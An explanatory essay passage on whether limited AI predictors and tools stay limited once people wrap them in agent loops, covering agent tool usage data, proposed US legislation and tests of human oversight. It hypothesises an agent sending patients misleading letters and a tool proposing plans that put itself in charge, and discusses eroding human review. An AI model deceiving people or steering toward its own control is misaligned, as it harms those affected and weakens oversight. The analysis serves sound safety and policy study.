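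Localization might go further, because it can in principle separate behaviours as well as facts. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* describes an experiment with a simple agent that could pursue diamonds or ghosts. The method put the two behaviours in separate modules, even though the researchers supervised only 1% of cases.

But deceptive plans are harder to tell from honest ones than diamonds are from ghosts. In a blinded drug trial, for example, the hospital has to keep patients and doctors from working out who is receiving the real drug. Designing such a trial means predicting what people will notice and what they will infer from it, then finding ways to prevent those inferences, which are skills a deceptive AI would also need.

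## Does a limited system stay limited once people build on it?

If developers can't filter the skills behind planning and deception out of the training data, they might instead limit what the system does by releasing a model that only answers questions. But its users can undo that limit with a few lines of code.

### From predictor to agent

Suppose a hospital needs 200 patients for a cancer trial by March. It has a predictor that returns the probability that a statement is true, and a programmer puts the predictor inside a simple loop:

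1. List some possible next steps, such as writing to family doctors, and ask the predictor how likely the hospital is to reach 200 patients after each one.
2. Carry out the step with the highest probability.
3. Add the result to a record.
4. Start again, and include the record in the next question.

The hospital now has an agent, because the loop selects actions for their effects on the world. The predictor has the same weights, its answers are as accurate and honest as before, and it still has no preference about whether the trial fills up.

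Other properties don't carry over to the whole system. Bengio and colleagues designed the Scientist AI predictor to keep no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a flawed predictor to follow a scheme over many answers. But the loop's record serves as a memory, and the loop also has a goal, which the programmer typed in.

An agent built on an honest predictor can still be dishonest. Suppose an accurate letter to patients would give the hospital a 40% chance of filling the trial, and a letter that exaggerates the drug's benefits would give it a 70% chance. An honest predictor reports both figures, and the loop sends the misleading letter because it has the higher chance. A guardrail could block the letter, but only if its designers had listed misleading patients as a harm. Scientist AI's safety theorem doesn't cover agents that people build on the predictor.

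The predictor itself may soon change. If the hospital later rewards it for answers that led to full trials, its training will depend on what its answers cause, and it can start to learn which ones lead to full trials.

According to the forum post *Tools want to become agents*, a tool might even propose this kind of arrangement. A tool looking for the best plan has to consider everything its owner could use, and the tool itself may be the most capable thing its owner has. If so, the best plan will tend to put the tool in charge of carrying it out. The tool could suggest this without any desire for power. Its owner could rule out such plans, but would then have to accept plans that look worse.

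### The pressure to remove people

The pseudonymous writer Gwern doubts that many owners will accept worse plans, and gives a commercial and a technical reason in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

The commercial reason is that having a person approve every action slows the process down, and this matters more as the AI gets faster. Say an AI takes nine days to plan an experiment and a doctor takes one day to check the plan. Skipping the check saves 10% of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times as fast, planning takes about two hours, and skipping the check saves 92%.

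People may also contribute less as AI improves. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from the programs' suggestions. Gwern reports that by about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided who won. But a chess team's only aim is to win, which the program represents completely, whereas a doctor who rejects an experiment may be protecting something that nobody told the AI about.

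The technical reason is that acting makes a system better at learning. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games, which brought it to a professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that weren't in those games.

A system that chooses its own data can also learn from far less of it. Suppose a drug works above some dose between 0 and 1,024 milligrams, and each test shows clearly whether a dose is high enough. A system that picks each dose after seeing the last result can halve the range with each test, so it can find the threshold to within a milligram in ten tests. If it picked doses at random, it would need about 2,000 tests, on average, to narrow the range as far.

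However, a doctor could approve all ten of those tests. The gain comes from choosing each test based on earlier results, and a tool can recommend the next test without being able to order it. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices inside the system, such as which parts of an input to focus on. They show that making choices improves learning, but those choices needn't affect the outside world. In laboratory research the choices do affect it, but the main advantage of letting the AI act is speed, so the technical argument partly depends on the commercial one.

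Events since the essay first appeared in 2016 support the commercial argument more clearly. Language models got most of their broad knowledge from pre-training, without acting on anything. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says companies are trying to turn these models into agents because users want agents and it makes business sense.

### What people connect to their models

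Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute measured part of this change in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examined 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent tool is a function that a model can call, such as one that sends an email. Developers bundle these tools into packages called servers, which follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

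Stein classified the tools by what they do and by the environment they give access to. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. Narrow tools give access to a constrained environment, such as one company's service, while general-purpose tools give access to an unconstrained one, such as the web.

| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
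|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Search one company's tickets | Reason through biomedical questions | Send cryptocurrency |
| General-purpose | Search the internet | Check the accessibility of any website | Use a computer through mouse clicks |

Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Among tools from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers that could act. AI also helps build the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

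Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a developer can install a tool and never call it. The data also left out companies' private tools, and software development accounted for about 90% of downloads, so the pattern in hospitals may be very different. A language model classified the tools. Human experts agreed with it 81% of the time about what a tool does, but only 72% of the time about whether it is general-purpose, so the rise from 41% to 50% is less certain than the rise in action tools.

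People also still build and use limited tools. Downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million in roughly a year, so perception and reasoning tools almost certainly gained users even as they lost share. Narrow tools made up 86% of those that developers published.

### Where limits last

Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened. This counts against the idea that competition quickly removes people from the process. But companies may restrict agents mainly because small errors add up over many steps, and that reason weakens as agents become more reliable.

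Limits may last longer where they make a system easier to check. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has obvious uses and risks, whereas a web browser can download a necessary file or a virus. Developers can therefore block or allow a narrow tool in advance, but someone has to review what an agent does with a general-purpose one. Stein also found that public tools for medical work tend to handle lesser tasks, such as processing images, rather than authorising prescriptions.

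Low cost is a less dependable reason for a system to stay narrow. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 5 to 13 a year. Suppose a narrow tool costs a hundredth as much as a general model for the same job. If the model's price falls by a factor of 10 a year and the tool's falls by a factor of 1.5 as hardware improves, the two will cost the same in about two and a half years.

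Aviation regulators have kept people in charge of passenger airliners by requiring pilots, even though airlines could save money without them. Gwern notes that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents and questions whether pilots make flights safer overall. The requirement is easy to enforce because an airliner is hard to hide and competing airlines have to follow the same rule. Limits on a model that anyone can copy are harder to enforce because copies are easy to hide and competitors don't all have to follow the same rule.

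YouTube's recommender originally predicted which video a viewer would watch next. The company later trained it with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, so it began to select videos for their effects on viewers. No law required YouTube to limit the system to prediction, and the company had chosen that design without promising it as a safety measure, so this case mainly shows how easily a limit disappears when nothing supports it. The US military, however, had explicitly promised to keep a person in the decision to use lethal force. By 2019, according to Gwern, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

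### What could hold a limit in place

A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can limit how many questions a customer asks, look for suspicious sequences and close accounts. But it can't see what the customer's code does with the answers, so it may miss a loop that sends questions slowly. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses these controls, and further training can restore knowledge the developer removed.

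Licensing would require a government to approve a model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency doing the tests. In the United States that agency is CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every leading model. A licence also depends on what testers saw at the time. Someone can later write a better scaffold that gets the same weights to do things the testers never observed.

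A law could instead limit a model's generality, meaning how many fields it may cover, but the main rules in force don't. The European Union's AI Act uses generality to decide which developers have extra duties, such as documenting their models and, for the most capable ones, assessing serious risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on another duty, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

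Most of the leading US proposals take the same approach. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each let the government block dangerous models. The table adds a fourth, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. None of the four was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main approach | Restricts generality? |
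|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards, with government testers inside companies | No, but could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on systems that match or exceed people in a broad range of fields | Yes, at human level or above |

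The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, which would reduce the commercial reward for removing people from the research. A press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

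The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to protecting a middle ground by law. Its main definition of a banned system would leave AlphaFold legal, because AlphaFold outperforms people in only one field. The definition also covers any system that people could "easily" modify to reach human level across many fields, so a developer couldn't escape the ban by selling the predictor and leaving customers to write the loop. Courts would have to decide what counts as easy, and as scaffolds improve, a model that was legal on release might become illegal without any change to its weights. A second definition covers any system, however narrow, that is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

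Restricting agents while encouraging tools could also make agents more dangerous when they do arrive. The forum post *llms as a planning overhang* argues that better predictors will make those agents more powerful. If a country banned agents for five years while its predictors kept improving, someone who broke the ban in the fifth year would get a far more capable agent than someone who broke it in the first. The post considers speeding up work on agents to keep this gap from growing. That would bring the danger forward, but the argument implies that a ban on agents needs to last or to loosen gradually.

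### How to tell whether a limit is holding

The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that a limit works, because perhaps nobody has tried hard to remove it. An independent team with the same access as customers could try to remove it every few months and publish how much time and money this took. If the cost fell from $1 million to $10,000 in a year, the limit would be failing even if no customer had removed it yet.

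A hospital that relies on its staff to approve an AI's proposals could test this limit by mixing in harmless copies of dangerous proposals and counting how many the staff reject. If the staff caught all of 59 randomly chosen test proposals, the hospital could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 20 proposals of that kind. They might still miss subtler dangers in plans from a more capable AI, so the hospital would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

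Researchers could also repeat the survey of people who deploy agents. If most still stopped their agents after ten steps, even when the agents could reliably run for hundreds, the agents' mistakes would no longer explain the limit. Stein points out that counting published tools will become less useful if agents start writing their own tools as they need them.

If most hospitals still kept a limit several years after a rival had dropped it and got faster results, that would be much stronger evidence that the limit is stable than if nobody had yet had a reason to drop it.
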